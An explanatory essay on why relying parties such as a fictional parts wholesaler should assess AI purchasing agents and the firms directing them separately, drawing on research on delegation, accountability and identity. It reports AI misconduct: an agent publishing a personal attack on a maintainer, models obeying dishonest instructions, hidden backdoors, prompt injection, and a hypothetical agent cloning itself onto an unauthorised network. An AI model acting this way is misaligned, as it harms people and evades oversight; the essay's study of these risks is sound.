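# Trust in AI agents and trust in the people who direct them: assessing and recording the two separately

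## What is meant by an agent, its principal and trust in each

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions for someone else with limited supervision. Most agents now in use are built around a large language model, a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and replies in text. Other software turns that text into actions, such as placing an order on a website, and passes the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, defines an agent by this repeated cycle of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. A chatbot that answers one question and stops would not be an agent under this definition.

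An agent's principal is the human or organisation on whose authority the agent acts and to whom others attribute its acts. A company that receives a request from an agent therefore has to form a view of both the software and the people who sent it. Security engineers, lawyers and AI developers have written about the relationship between agent and principal, often using the same words for different things.

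### The parties to an order

A wholesaler sells vehicle parts to garages and transport firms. (The firms are fictional and the figures illustrative.) Some of its customers now order through purchasing agents instead of by email. The agents check prices, compare delivery dates and place orders at any hour. One of these customers, a bus company with 60 vehicles, has a workshop manager who tells its agent to keep four weeks of brake pads in stock and spend no more than €3,000 a week. A purchasing-service firm runs the agent for the bus company, and an AI company built the model and the agent software. On Tuesday night the agent orders 40 sets of pads at €55 each, €2,200 in all. The wholesaler must accept the order, refuse it or hold it for a member of staff.

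| Role | In the example | What this party decides |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The bus company | What to buy, for what purpose and with what money |
| Employee who gives the instruction | The workshop manager | The wording of the task |
| Operator | The purchasing-service firm | The agent's settings, tools and access |
| Developer | The AI company | How the model and the agent software work |
| Agent | The purchasing agent | The individual steps, within its limits |
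| Relying party | The wholesaler | Whether to deal with the agent, and on what terms |

The principal is the bus company, not the workshop manager. The manager has authority to instruct the agent because the company has given the manager the job of buying parts, and that authority does not cover buying parts for a cousin's garage.

The operator is whoever configures and runs the agent. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the operator chooses the models and tools, sets policies and is responsible for day-to-day operation. The paper also notes that a user may ask for something the operator's policy forbids. If the bus company installed and ran the agent itself, it would be both operator and principal. The two roles are often separate, though, because specialist suppliers now sell agents as a service to firms with no technical staff. *Governing AI Agents* (2025)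 makes a similar distinction between those who design agents, those who make them available and those who use them.

"Relying party" comes from the field of digital identity. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to an entity that relies on someone else's assertion of a person's identity to process a transaction or grant access. The wholesaler fits this description, but it also relies on the agent to get the order right.

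All this is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that companies mostly used agents for internal work or gave customer-facing ones narrow tasks under strict limits. But consumers, who don't need a risk department's approval, had begun to use their own agents to access companies' services.

### Two meanings of "principal"

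In computer security, a principal is any identity that a system can authenticate by checking proof such as a password or a cryptographic key. IDESG, a digital identity group, cites a definition of this kind from the glossary of SAML, a widely used login standard. Agents fit this definition as well as people do. Google Cloud's access control documentation page *IAM principals* lists agent identities as a type of principal alongside human accounts, and Hemrajani, in *What's new in IAM*, describes them as a "first-class principal type". *KYA* (2026) proposes a trust layer for autonomous systems in which a scheme called "Know Your Principal" covers human users, agents and automated services and keeps all their trust scores in one table. The "principal hierarchy" in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also includes the main agent and the sub-agents it starts.

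The AI company Anthropic uses "principal" in another sense in its guidance for its model Claude. Principals are those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, namely Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its platform, and users. In this sense, a developer with no interest in a set of brake pads can be a principal of the agent that buys them.

"Principal" here has its older sense, from the law of agency, and means the human or organisation behind the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the legal relationships among principal, agent and third party. Once an agent has acted properly for a known principal, it in effect drops out, leaving a relationship between the principal and the third party. If a bus company's agent buys parts from a wholesaler, the wholesaler's customer is the bus company. Microsoft avoids some of the confusion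 by using a separate word, "sponsor", for the human who answers for decisions about an agent's lifecycle and access, but a sponsor may be someone in the IT department with no experience of buying parts.

The clash affects anyone who audits such a system, because a log entry that reads "principal: purchasing-agent-7" identifies the software but not the customer.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

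Agent trust is a relying party's expectation that the agent will carry out instructions competently, securely and within its limits. The wholesaler uses it to predict failures of execution, such as ordering the wrong part number, ordering 400 sets when the manager wanted 40, exceeding the weekly budget, or placing an order because an attacker hid instructions in a web page the agent read.

Principal trust is a relying party's expectation that the principal will give legitimate instructions, supervise the agent and take responsibility for the result. It concerns different risks from agent trust. For example, the bus company may order goods it cannot pay for, ignore warnings that its agent has gone wrong, or disown a valid order after the lorry has left.

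Either expectation can be mistaken. Reid and colleagues define trust as a stance that one actor takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that warrants it. Suppose the wholesaler expects one order in a hundred to contain an error, but the true rate is one in twenty. It trusts the agent too much, and will discover this only by checking orders. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call matching trust to true capability "trust calibration". They consider it difficult, partly because current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent's own report that an order is correct is therefore weak evidence.

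They define trust as a delegator's degree of belief that a delegatee can execute a task in line with explicit constraints and implicit intent. That delegator picks whom to employ and knows what it asked for, whereas the wholesaler picked neither the bus company nor the agent. The wholesaler normally cannot read the manager's instruction either, so it has to judge without seeing it whether 40 sets of pads is a faithful reading. The definition still works for a relying party like the wholesaler, but that party has less evidence to go on.

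Tomašev and colleagues separate trust from reputation, which they define as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. A principal's reputation is likewise the shared record of past conduct from which others may form trust. Trust is private and depends on context. They also describe trust as a threshold that the delegator sets, which is hard to reconcile with trust as a degree of belief. It is clearer to separate the two. The wholesaler forms an expectation and sets a threshold which that expectation must meet for a particular order. An agent with an excellent record may meet the threshold for €200 of wiper blades but not for a €20,000 gearbox that the wholesaler cannot take back. A competitor could read the same record and set a different threshold.

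A shared record helps only while it stays attached to the party that earned it. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities, so twenty apparently independent customers who praise the same agent might all be that one party. In an identity reset, a party abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Reid and colleagues describe both as hazards of open networks, where nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent.

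### What trust can rest on

The same authors distinguish three bases for trust. Trust by provenance rests on direct knowledge of the other party. The wholesaler has this knowledge of a stock-control agent it runs itself, and perhaps of a customer whose managers it has known for ten years. Trust by mediation rests on a third party that vouches for the other party. For example, a trade marketplace might check the registration of every member firm and hold members to common rules. Inference from behaviour rests on past dealings, such as six months of accurate orders and prompt payment from a firm the wholesaler knows nothing else about.

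Reid and colleagues tie these bases to the setting in which agents meet. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can rely on provenance. Organisations that share a framework can rely on it to mediate. On the open internet, trustworthiness can only be inferred from behaviour, and a party can manipulate that inference by behaving well until a large enough order arrives. They conclude that without trustworthy public infrastructure, nobody can reliably establish trustworthiness there. The cryptographic standards exist, but agents do not yet have an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, the free service that issues certificates to websites. A wholesaler's position is perhaps less bleak, since payment in advance removes much of what it would otherwise have to infer about a stranger.

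The basis for trust can differ between the principal and the agent behind a single order. The wholesaler may have known the bus company for a decade and its agent for a week.

### Authority, delegation and credentials

The wholesaler's trust in an agent, however strong, does not give the agent the right to buy anything. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), on payments between AI agents, states that "capability is not authority". The purchasing agent may be able to order an engine and choose the right model, but if the bus company limited it to brake parts, it has no authority to order one. A company can also give wide authority to an agent that gets half its orders wrong.

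Delegation is a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent. Tomašev and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The narrower sense suits the wholesaler's case because the bus company remains accountable when software does its buying. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* also holds that the principal retains legal accountability, and that controls such as verification and monitoring keep the agent's conduct within bounds.

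The wholesaler decides separately whether to let the agent into its ordering system. NIST uses "authorize" for granting this kind of access. An order needs both the bus company's mandate and the wholesaler's permission, and neither implies the other.

Parties can put such facts into credentials, which are signed digital statements about a party, for example that a certain firm exists or that it has allowed a certain agent to spend €3,000 a week. The digital signature lets the wholesaler verify who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the wholesaler still has to rely on the issuer for the statement's truth. Under NIST's narrower definition, a credential ties an identity to something its holder possesses and controls, such as a device holding a cryptographic key.

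### Accountability

A party is accountable if others can identify it, it owes them an explanation of what it did, and it faces consequences for its actions. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, start from Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, also gives the forum three powers, which are to request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. Kun finds all three in Magna Carta, which in 1215 let four of 25 elected barons confront the king over an offence and gave the 25 the right to use force if he offered no redress.

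Neither list includes identification, presumably because a forum that questions someone already knows who that is. Nobody can assume this with agents. Nguyen and colleagues recount a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, proposed a change to matplotlib, a prominent Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X, all under an identity that passed for human. Its operator could not be identified for more than a week, so during that time there was no person to question.

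A principal can be identified without the relying party learning their name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese scheme in which one institution can link a reference code to a real person and another can link the same code to an agent. The service that deals with the agent sees only proof that the agent has a verified principal.

An agent can partly explain its actions by keeping logs and producing a justification on request. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks what it would take for agents to give accounts, demand them from others and improve as a result. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state, so an agent's account of itself may be inaccurate.

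Consequences are harder to impose. Nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system, and Nguyen and colleagues hold that it has no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions. They base this on a conceptual argument that draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, one of whom said "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". They did not test how agents respond to penalties. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the more practical problem that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of a failed business open a "phoenix company" to escape its liabilities. Kun holds that there is no accountability without sanctions.

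This holds for ordinary sanctions, but some writers propose new ones. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will have to give AI agents incentives of their own, on the assumption that they will pursue goals in ways their principals cannot predict. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that agents could be required to hold registered capital or insurance against the damage they cause. The wholesaler can already block a bad agent, which stops the bad orders but inconveniences the bus company, which must find another way to buy its brake pads. Reid and colleagues, who think dismissal and liability do not deter agents, want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, much as managers answer for their staff.

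## Whether one assessment of trust is enough

A relying party could save work by giving each customer a single trust score for both the firm and its software. One score would be enough if the two failed together, or if the same response suited both kinds of failure.

Here, a "sound" principal is one that deserves principal trust, and a "sound" agent is one that deserves agent trust. The wholesaler can meet four combinations of principal and agent (the cases and figures are illustrative).

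| Principal | Agent | What happens | What the wholesaler should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | The bus company wants 40 sets of brake pads, its agent orders 40, and the company pays on time | Accept the order and check a sample of later ones |
| Sound | Unsound | The agent misreads a stock figure and orders 400 sets | Hold the order, ring the workshop and lower the agent's order limit until the operator fixes the fault, but leave the company's credit terms alone |
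| Unsound | Sound | A haulage firm close to bankruptcy tells its agent to buy €18,000 of gearboxes on credit, which the firm will resell for cash. The agent finds the right models at a good price | Demand payment in advance or close the account, but keep serving other customers who use the same agent |
| Unsound | Unsound | A firm with no premises pays with stolen card details, and its agent obeys instructions hidden in web pages | Refuse the order, and don't accept a better agent or a new card as a sufficient cure |

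A single score works badly in the mixed cases. Suppose the bus company and the haulage firm have each placed 100 orders, and ten of each customer's orders went wrong. The bus company's agent chose ten wrong part numbers, and the company returned those goods and paid for the rest. The haulage firm left ten invoices unpaid. Both customers score 90%. If the wholesaler rings customers to confirm their orders, it will catch the wrong parts, but the haulage firm will confirm orders it does not intend to pay for. If the wholesaler asks for payment in advance, it protects itself against the haulage firm but annoys the bus company, whose agent will still choose wrong parts.

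Tomašev and colleagues list the security threats from delegators and delegatees separately. A malicious delegator may assign illegal tasks, probe an agent for weaknesses or word a task to get past its safety filters. A malicious delegatee may steal data, return subtly corrupted results or hide a backdoor in work that otherwise looks fine. Most unsound agents are probably not malicious, and Tomašev and colleagues think that present-day agents mostly have no hidden agenda. They also warn that incompetence and malice look alike when nobody can inspect the work.

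### A sound agent with a bad instruction

The haulage firm's agent did its job well, yet the wholesaler lost €18,000 on the gearboxes it ordered. This is a problem for anyone who keeps records on agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a trustworthy agent which strictly follows malicious human instructions may suffer unfair damage to its reputation. That damage harms the agent's operator and honest customers such as the bus company, whose orders the wholesaler may start to hold because they come from the same product.

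They propose that agents examine the requests they receive, ask for more context where needed and refuse where appropriate. They also propose that audits of agent markets distinguish an agent's execution failures from malicious directives, so that liability goes to the right party.

Refusal helps only when the agent can see that something is wrong with an instruction. An agent told to claim a charity discount for a haulage firm could refuse, and if it complies, it deserves some of the damage to its reputation. But an instruction to buy gearboxes on credit looks the same whether or not the principal intends to pay. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a determined principal can also split an illicit plan into tasks that each look harmless. In such cases the agent cannot earn a better record, and only a separate assessment of the principal assigns the loss of trust to the party responsible.

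### What people ask for and what agents do

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports 13 experiments that measured how often people give dishonest instructions and how often agents obey them, neither of which Tomašev and colleagues measure.

The first two studies had 597 and 801 participants in the United States. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every spot reported. The true total was 35 and the highest possible claim was 60, so a liar could gain up to 25 cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them. In the first study the researchers made the second group delegate. In the second study people could choose, and about half chose the program. The two studies had almost the same results.

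| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person, without a program | 95% |
| By stating what the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of example reports to train the program on (accurate, partly inflated, or always six) | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

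Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who writes a rule to report every two as a six has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Their scoring biases the results somewhat towards this explanation, because it counted six of the dial's seven settings as cheating. But the main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

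In the third study, 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, judging by what the principals later said they had intended. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. They then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and later tried three other models. Human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing cost them money.

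A fourth study applied the same design to tax evasion, with 695 principals and 869 human agents. Principals earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Here they did intend slightly more cheating when they instructed machines. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

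Human and machine agents both nearly always complied with requests to report die rolls honestly. When the principal asked for full cheating, meaning reporting a six every time or declaring no income, human agents carried out between about 25% and 40% of the requests. Machine agents carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the principal's message. A principal who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. An operator could add one automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition for it.

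These experiments separate what the principal asks from what the agent does. In the first two studies the program followed its settings, so the differences in honesty came from the principals. In the later studies the researchers gave the same instructions to different agents. They also gave machines the instructions that people had written for humans, and gave humans the ones written for machines, and the gap in compliance remained. Someone who sees only an honest report therefore can't tell whether it came from an honest principal or from a dishonest one whose agent refused.

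Obedience is also hard to account for in a trust score. An honest principal will rate a purchasing agent highly for doing exactly what the principal wants, but that obedience doesn't protect the wholesaler it buys from if the principal is dishonest.

Developers released the models in these experiments between June 2023 and December 2024 and have since replaced them with far more capable ones, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to the agents on sale in late 2026. Newer models may refuse more often, although GPT-4, the oldest in this group, responded best to warnings. The results on how people use rules, examples and dials don't depend on any language model, since those programs were simple algorithms. But the stakes were only a few cents, and a workshop manager spending an employer's money may behave differently.

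If principals ask agents to cheat this readily, a gap in the guidance from Reid and colleagues matters. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. Yet they state that they do not examine failures in which that party, the human principal, breaks governance rules it agreed to. This limit is fair for a study of how agents interact, but they also offer their framework to companies as a tool for deciding whether to deploy agents and with which controls. A trade marketplace that relied on the framework alone would have no guidance on a member firm that agrees to the rules and then tells its agent to break them.

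### Whether anyone can trust software

Some writers would object to the term "agent trust". Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. People and software are not peers, so on this view nobody can trust an AI system. Bryson adds that nobody should need to, because engineers can establish how likely a system is to perform its task, and the law can hold the people behind it to account. After each fatal driverless car crash, Bryson writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did, and the companies had to answer for it. Bryson fears that firms will otherwise blame the software for the damage they cause, and writes that an AI system with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company".

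Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the conditions for trust. To trust someone to do something, a person must be confident that they will do it, believe them competent, and be vulnerable if they don't. AI can meet these three conditions. But the person must also be open to betrayal, not just disappointment, and must believe that the other party acts from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship. Ryan holds that AI fails these last two conditions because it feels nothing and cannot bear responsibility, so people can only rely on it. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but they would be wrong to trust him. Similarly, eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms, and trust the company and its staff. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats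 talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and that things with functions have obligations of a kind. A heart ought to pump blood, and a satnav ought to give an accurate route. People may therefore have normative expectations of an AI system as well as predictions about it. They illustrate the difference with a colleague who always brings spare sandwiches to work. Others may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he has no obligation to. Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily speak of trusting a well-maintained car, and that patients may refuse to rely on a good diagnostic system they do not trust.

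Carter and Nyrup raised an objection close to the wholesaler's problem. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. It could do that perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and under Kelp and Simion's account it would then count as fully trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. By the same reasoning, the haulage firm's agent is trustworthy at buying gearboxes, and whether the purchase is honest is a question about the firm.

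Others defend a separate kind of trust between humans and AI. Materne, Canali and Chiffi (2025), who study apps that help people manage diabetes, argue in *Trust in Medical AI* that it shares a core of reliance, ethical principles and exposure to risk with trust between people. Between people the ethical part concerns goodwill and moral obligation, but with AI it concerns transparency, fairness and respect for human autonomy, so the account avoids attributing feelings to an app. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, object that some ethical requirements in an earlier account of this kind, such as accountability and data governance, are presumably met by people and not by algorithms.

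Song and colleagues prefer to assess a whole network, in which the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it and the surrounding social and legal system must each meet a separate minimum standard. They reject a weighted sum of the parts, and their reasons also apply to the wholesaler, because a very reliable agent could then make up for a fraudulent owner. But they still want one overall verdict on the network, which is less useful to a wholesaler that has to decide whether to ring the workshop or ask for payment first.

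The dispute has little effect on the number of assessments. Bryson and Ryan would call the wholesaler's expectation of the agent reliance rather than trust, but they would still want someone to measure it, and to judge the people behind the agent separately. If the bus company pays its invoices mainly because the wholesaler could sue, then under Ryan's definition the wholesaler only relies on the company too. To decide on an order, the wholesaler needs only an expectation about conduct, whatever the motive. Bryson and Ryan's lasting contribution is the point that an agent's good record should not excuse the firm that sent it from responsibility.

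### Giving a reputation only to people

*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) goes further and argues that outsiders should keep no reputation for agents. Liu's unit is the "civilization", one human together with a permanent record of that person's commitments and the interchangeable agents that act on it. Agents are replaced, hold no lasting records of their own and cannot bear legal responsibility. A reputation needs to attach to something durable, which the human and the record are. The framework is for individuals, though Liu says it extends to organisations, with a legal person in place of the human.

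The legal part of the argument is strong. Liu cites American legislation on electronic transactions that treats an automated agent as "a tool of the person" who uses it. There is also an argument from incentives, which is that a person who missed deadlines could not shift the blame to a discarded agent. Outsiders would count only judgments that both sides had signed, such as an agreement that one of them had met a deadline. The scheme can't stop someone from running several civilizations under different pseudonyms. Liu concedes this but expects people to be discouraged because each new identity starts without the reputation of the old one.

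Liu still assesses agents, but does so inside the civilization. An agent's authority is the lowest of three limits, set by how much of the owner's records it can read, its behavioural trust tier, and whether a human must approve the action. The behavioural tier belongs to the agent's role, so a replacement inherits its predecessor's record. The owner sees all this, while an outsider sees only a signed statement of what the agent may do.

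For the wholesaler, this works as long as the bus company puts mistakes right. It works less well if the company can't afford to, or if the wrong part has already gone into a bus. It also hides faults that customers share. Suppose ten honest firms use the same agent software, and an update makes it confuse left-hand and right-hand parts. Under Liu's scheme, the wholesaler would mark down all ten firms and might take weeks to notice that they shared a software supplier.

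One of Liu's own experiments gives another reason to assess the agent itself. In 1,908 trials, Liu gave a frontier model research questions, sometimes with a wrong answer attributed to another agent. When the wrong answer came first, the model adopted it 54.2% of the time if it could only search the web, but 4.2% of the time if it could also open pages and run code. Liu reports the results as exploratory because a check on the model's use of tools failed. Still, the gap is large, and it came from the agent's set-up, so an owner's reputation for keeping promises would not reveal it.

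### Judging agents by their conduct alone

The opposite proposal is to ignore the principal and score what the agent does. Liu describes two decades of research on computational trust models that score agents. Tomašev and colleagues discuss, among other designs, a tamper-proof ledger of each agent's completed tasks that records deadlines, resource use and output quality.

A single assessment based on the agent's record has advantages. The wholesaler can deal with strangers without asking for identity documents or prying into anyone's business. The assessment also measures what the wholesaler cares about, which is whether the right order arrives and someone pays for it. If a dishonest principal corrupts an agent's conduct, the record should eventually show it. For a €200 order of wiper blades, paid in advance, the wholesaler probably needs nothing more.

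But the record describes an agent working for a particular principal. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the same models that reported honestly for honest principals cheated for dishonest ones. A hundred good orders for the bus company are therefore decent evidence that the agent can find the right part, but almost no evidence of what it would do for the haulage firm. The bus company could also get new owners who keep the agent, and its spotless record would then describe its work for the previous owners.

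Principals can distort such a record in other ways. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can build a good score by taking only easy, low-risk tasks, and that a malicious delegator can report false failures to damage a competitor's agent. A principal can also reset an agent's identity to get rid of its bad record.

Publishing an agent's record may even help people who want a dishonest agent find one. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals see agents' past die-roll reports before choosing one. The principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

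## Identifying the principal and checking who they are

A wholesaler can judge a principal separately from its agent only if it knows who the principal is. This is often hard to work out, because several parties shape what an agent does. In *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and colleagues describe how one company trains the model, another may host it and give it standing instructions, a third may build it into a product with its own instructions and tools, and the user types a request. If the user is at work, their employer is also involved. These instructions can conflict, and the developer's instructions override the user's for reasons of safety and security.

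In law, an agency relationship arises when a principal indicates that an agent should act for it, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps the right to control the agent. Cheong and colleagues apply this definition to AI products and get different answers. A traveller who tells an airline's booking agent to find a flight under $300 is at best a third party, dealing with the airline through the airline's agent. Someone who uses the coding tool Cursor to update a blog has no agent in the legal sense, because Cursor works under the user's name. They also invent a literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch manuscripts to publishers. The author is the principal, and the legal agent is the agency, not its software.

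They conclude that agency law fits AI agents badly and may shield the companies that control them. Their case against treating software as a legal agent is strong, since software cannot make agreements, own property or lose a licence. But the wholesaler still has to find out whose authority the software acts on. *How to Count AIs* calls this "thin" identification and compares it with the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Thin identification also requires telling agents apart, or one agent's principal may be held legally responsible for what another agent did. In the paper's opening story, set in 2030, an assistant that is improving a home internet connection starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. The group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission, and the only name on the decision is that of an agent nobody claims.

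### Four questions for finding the principal

A relying party can narrow the field by asking four questions in this order:

1. Who gave the agent its goal?
2. Who can stop it?
3. Who benefits from what it does?
4. Who has agreed to answer for it?

Goal and control come first because they correspond to the tests in agency law. Whoever gave the agent its goal is the obvious candidate for principal. This normally rules out the developer and the operator, since neither decides, for example, whether a bus company needs brake pads. An employee's goal counts as the employer's if it falls within the employee's job.

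The airline's booking agent acts for the airline, even though the traveller gave it a goal, because the airline decides what it may sell and can withdraw it from service. A relying party therefore needs to check more than who set the goal. Being able to stop an agent here means having the right to end its authority, not just the technical means of switching it off. A developer may be able to cut off access to its model, but that doesn't make the developer a party to the order.

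Who benefits from an agent's action is weaker evidence of who its principal is, since even the wholesaler benefits from an order. It can still point to an interest that nobody has mentioned. Cheong and colleagues imagine that LitAI's agents might favour LitAI's partner publishers. Similarly, a purchasing-service firm could take commission from a brake-pad maker, and the bus company might later dispute an order that its agent placed to earn the firm that commission.

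An agreement to accept responsibility for the agent confirms what the other answers suggest. It comes last because people can sign for agents they neither direct nor control, sometimes for a fee. Such a signature gives the wholesaler someone to claim against but doesn't reveal who sent the agent. The agreement's wording also matters. Cheong and colleagues warn that providers use terms of service to narrow their duties, and may make users approve an agent's actions afterwards so that a bad result looks like the user's own decision. If nobody has accepted responsibility, the wholesaler has only a likely principal, and should ask for confirmation or take payment before shipping.

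Two common arrangements illustrate the questions. In one, the bus company's workshop manager uses an AI agent from a personal subscription to order parts for work. In the other, the company hires an agent from the purchasing-service firm.

| Question | The manager's own agent | The hired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the goal? | The manager, as part of a job the bus company assigned | The bus company, through the manager |
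| Who can stop it? | The manager can switch it off, and the company can order the manager to do so | The bus company can withdraw the task, and the service firm can switch the agent off |
| Who benefits? | The bus company, if the parts go into its buses | The bus company, though the service firm earns a fee and perhaps commission |
| Who agreed to answer for it? | Possibly nobody at the company | The bus company for its orders and the service firm for its service, as far as their contracts go |
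| Likely principal | The bus company if it lets the manager buy this way, otherwise the manager | The bus company |

The manager's own agent is the harder case, because the wholesaler may not notice it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. The rest run them on shared access keys (45.6%) or on human staff's credentials. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's cloud systems, and because the engineer had already signed in to them, it used the engineer's credentials. The anecdote comes from a deployment by HYPR, which sells a product for this problem, but it is plausible.

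If the manager's agent signs in to the wholesaler's site with the manager's password, its order looks exactly like one the manager typed. The wholesaler can require customers to declare their agents. It can also ask the bus company, not just the manager, whether the company accepts orders placed this way. Until the company says yes, the wholesaler would be unwise to count on it to pay.

When the bus company hires an agent from a service firm, the firm is the bus company's legal agent if the reasoning about LitAI carries over. Cheong and colleagues argue that such a provider must take full responsibility for what its software does, because software cannot be liable to the client or put the client's interests ahead of the provider's. The service firm may run agents for 50 clients from one account, so an order that doesn't name the client identifies only the firm. The wholesaler should then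 treat the firm as the buyer until it names someone else.

### What each check proves

Once the wholesaler has a candidate, it has to check that this party exists and that the agent really comes from it.

The easiest check is whether the sender controls a particular web domain. The wholesaler picks a random code and asks the firm to publish it in the domain's settings, which only someone with administrative access can do. Let's Encrypt tests for control in a similar way before it issues a certificate. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an equivalent for agents, in which an agent proves that it controls the private key tied to its identifier by signing a message with it. Neither test identifies the person or organisation that controls the domain or the key. A fraudster can register a domain one letter away from the bus company's and pass. The check is therefore most useful when the wholesaler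 already knows the right domain, for example from ten years of invoices.

A verified business identity ties the order to a registered organisation. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code used mainly in financial markets. Issuers accredited by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) check an applicant's details against official registers, then publish its legal name, its address and any parent companies it has reported. An LEI shows that an organisation exists, but the codes are public, so anyone could copy the bus company's into an order. The digital form, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), solves this problem with a signed credential that only its holder can use. It can also name a person and the role in which they act for the organisation. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the organisations building ways to verify agents. Many small firms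 have no LEI, so the wholesaler would have to look them up in a national company register.

Even a perfect check of a business's identity reveals little about its conduct. The haulage firm that bought gearboxes it could not pay for would have passed such a check. A registered company can also conceal who owns it. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate, so that anyone harmed could trace the act to the owners. A-corps would need new legislation, whereas a wholesaler can already look up an ordinary company.

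Government identity, such as a passport or an electronic ID card, proves that a particular human is who they claim to be. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) mention Estonia's card, which citizens use to sign contracts online. Government identity is the natural check for a sole trader, who is both the person and the business. It would prove the workshop manager's name but not their job, so the wholesaler would still need the bus company to confirm the job. Adler and colleagues also advise institutions to reconsider their confidence in identity checks that rely on selfies, because AI can produce convincing fakes.

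Their own proposal is a credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, perhaps a government that already assigns tax numbers, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder's device can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it has a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person, and websites cannot link these pseudonyms even if they collude with the issuer. A website can still recognise a banned user who tries to sign up again with the same credential. This limits Sybil attacks, though a person who obtains credentials from several issuers could still open several accounts.

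The design depends on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, as they were in 2024. The offline check is probably safer to rely on, because a cryptographic scheme is secure only until someone finds an attack on it.

Adler and colleagues hope that personhood credentials will help against "misleading agents", which misrepresent whose goals they serve. The benefit to the wholesaler is modest, because a credential would show that some human is behind an order but not that the human works for the bus company, and a person could lend or sell a credential. The strong privacy protection also limits accountability, since the wholesaler could block the pseudonym but could not find out who was responsible for an unpaid invoice.

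A named responsible employee gives the wholesaler someone to ring. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* reports that "no anonymous agents" has become a baseline in the industry, with leading suppliers of identity software tying every agent to a verified human or organisational sponsor. If the organisation confirms the name, the wholesaler knows who is answerable for the agent, but not whether that person supervises it. An analysis cited in *AI Identity* found 144 non-human identities for every human one in large organisations. Most of these are probably ordinary automated accounts, but an employee whose name is on hundreds of them can't watch them all.

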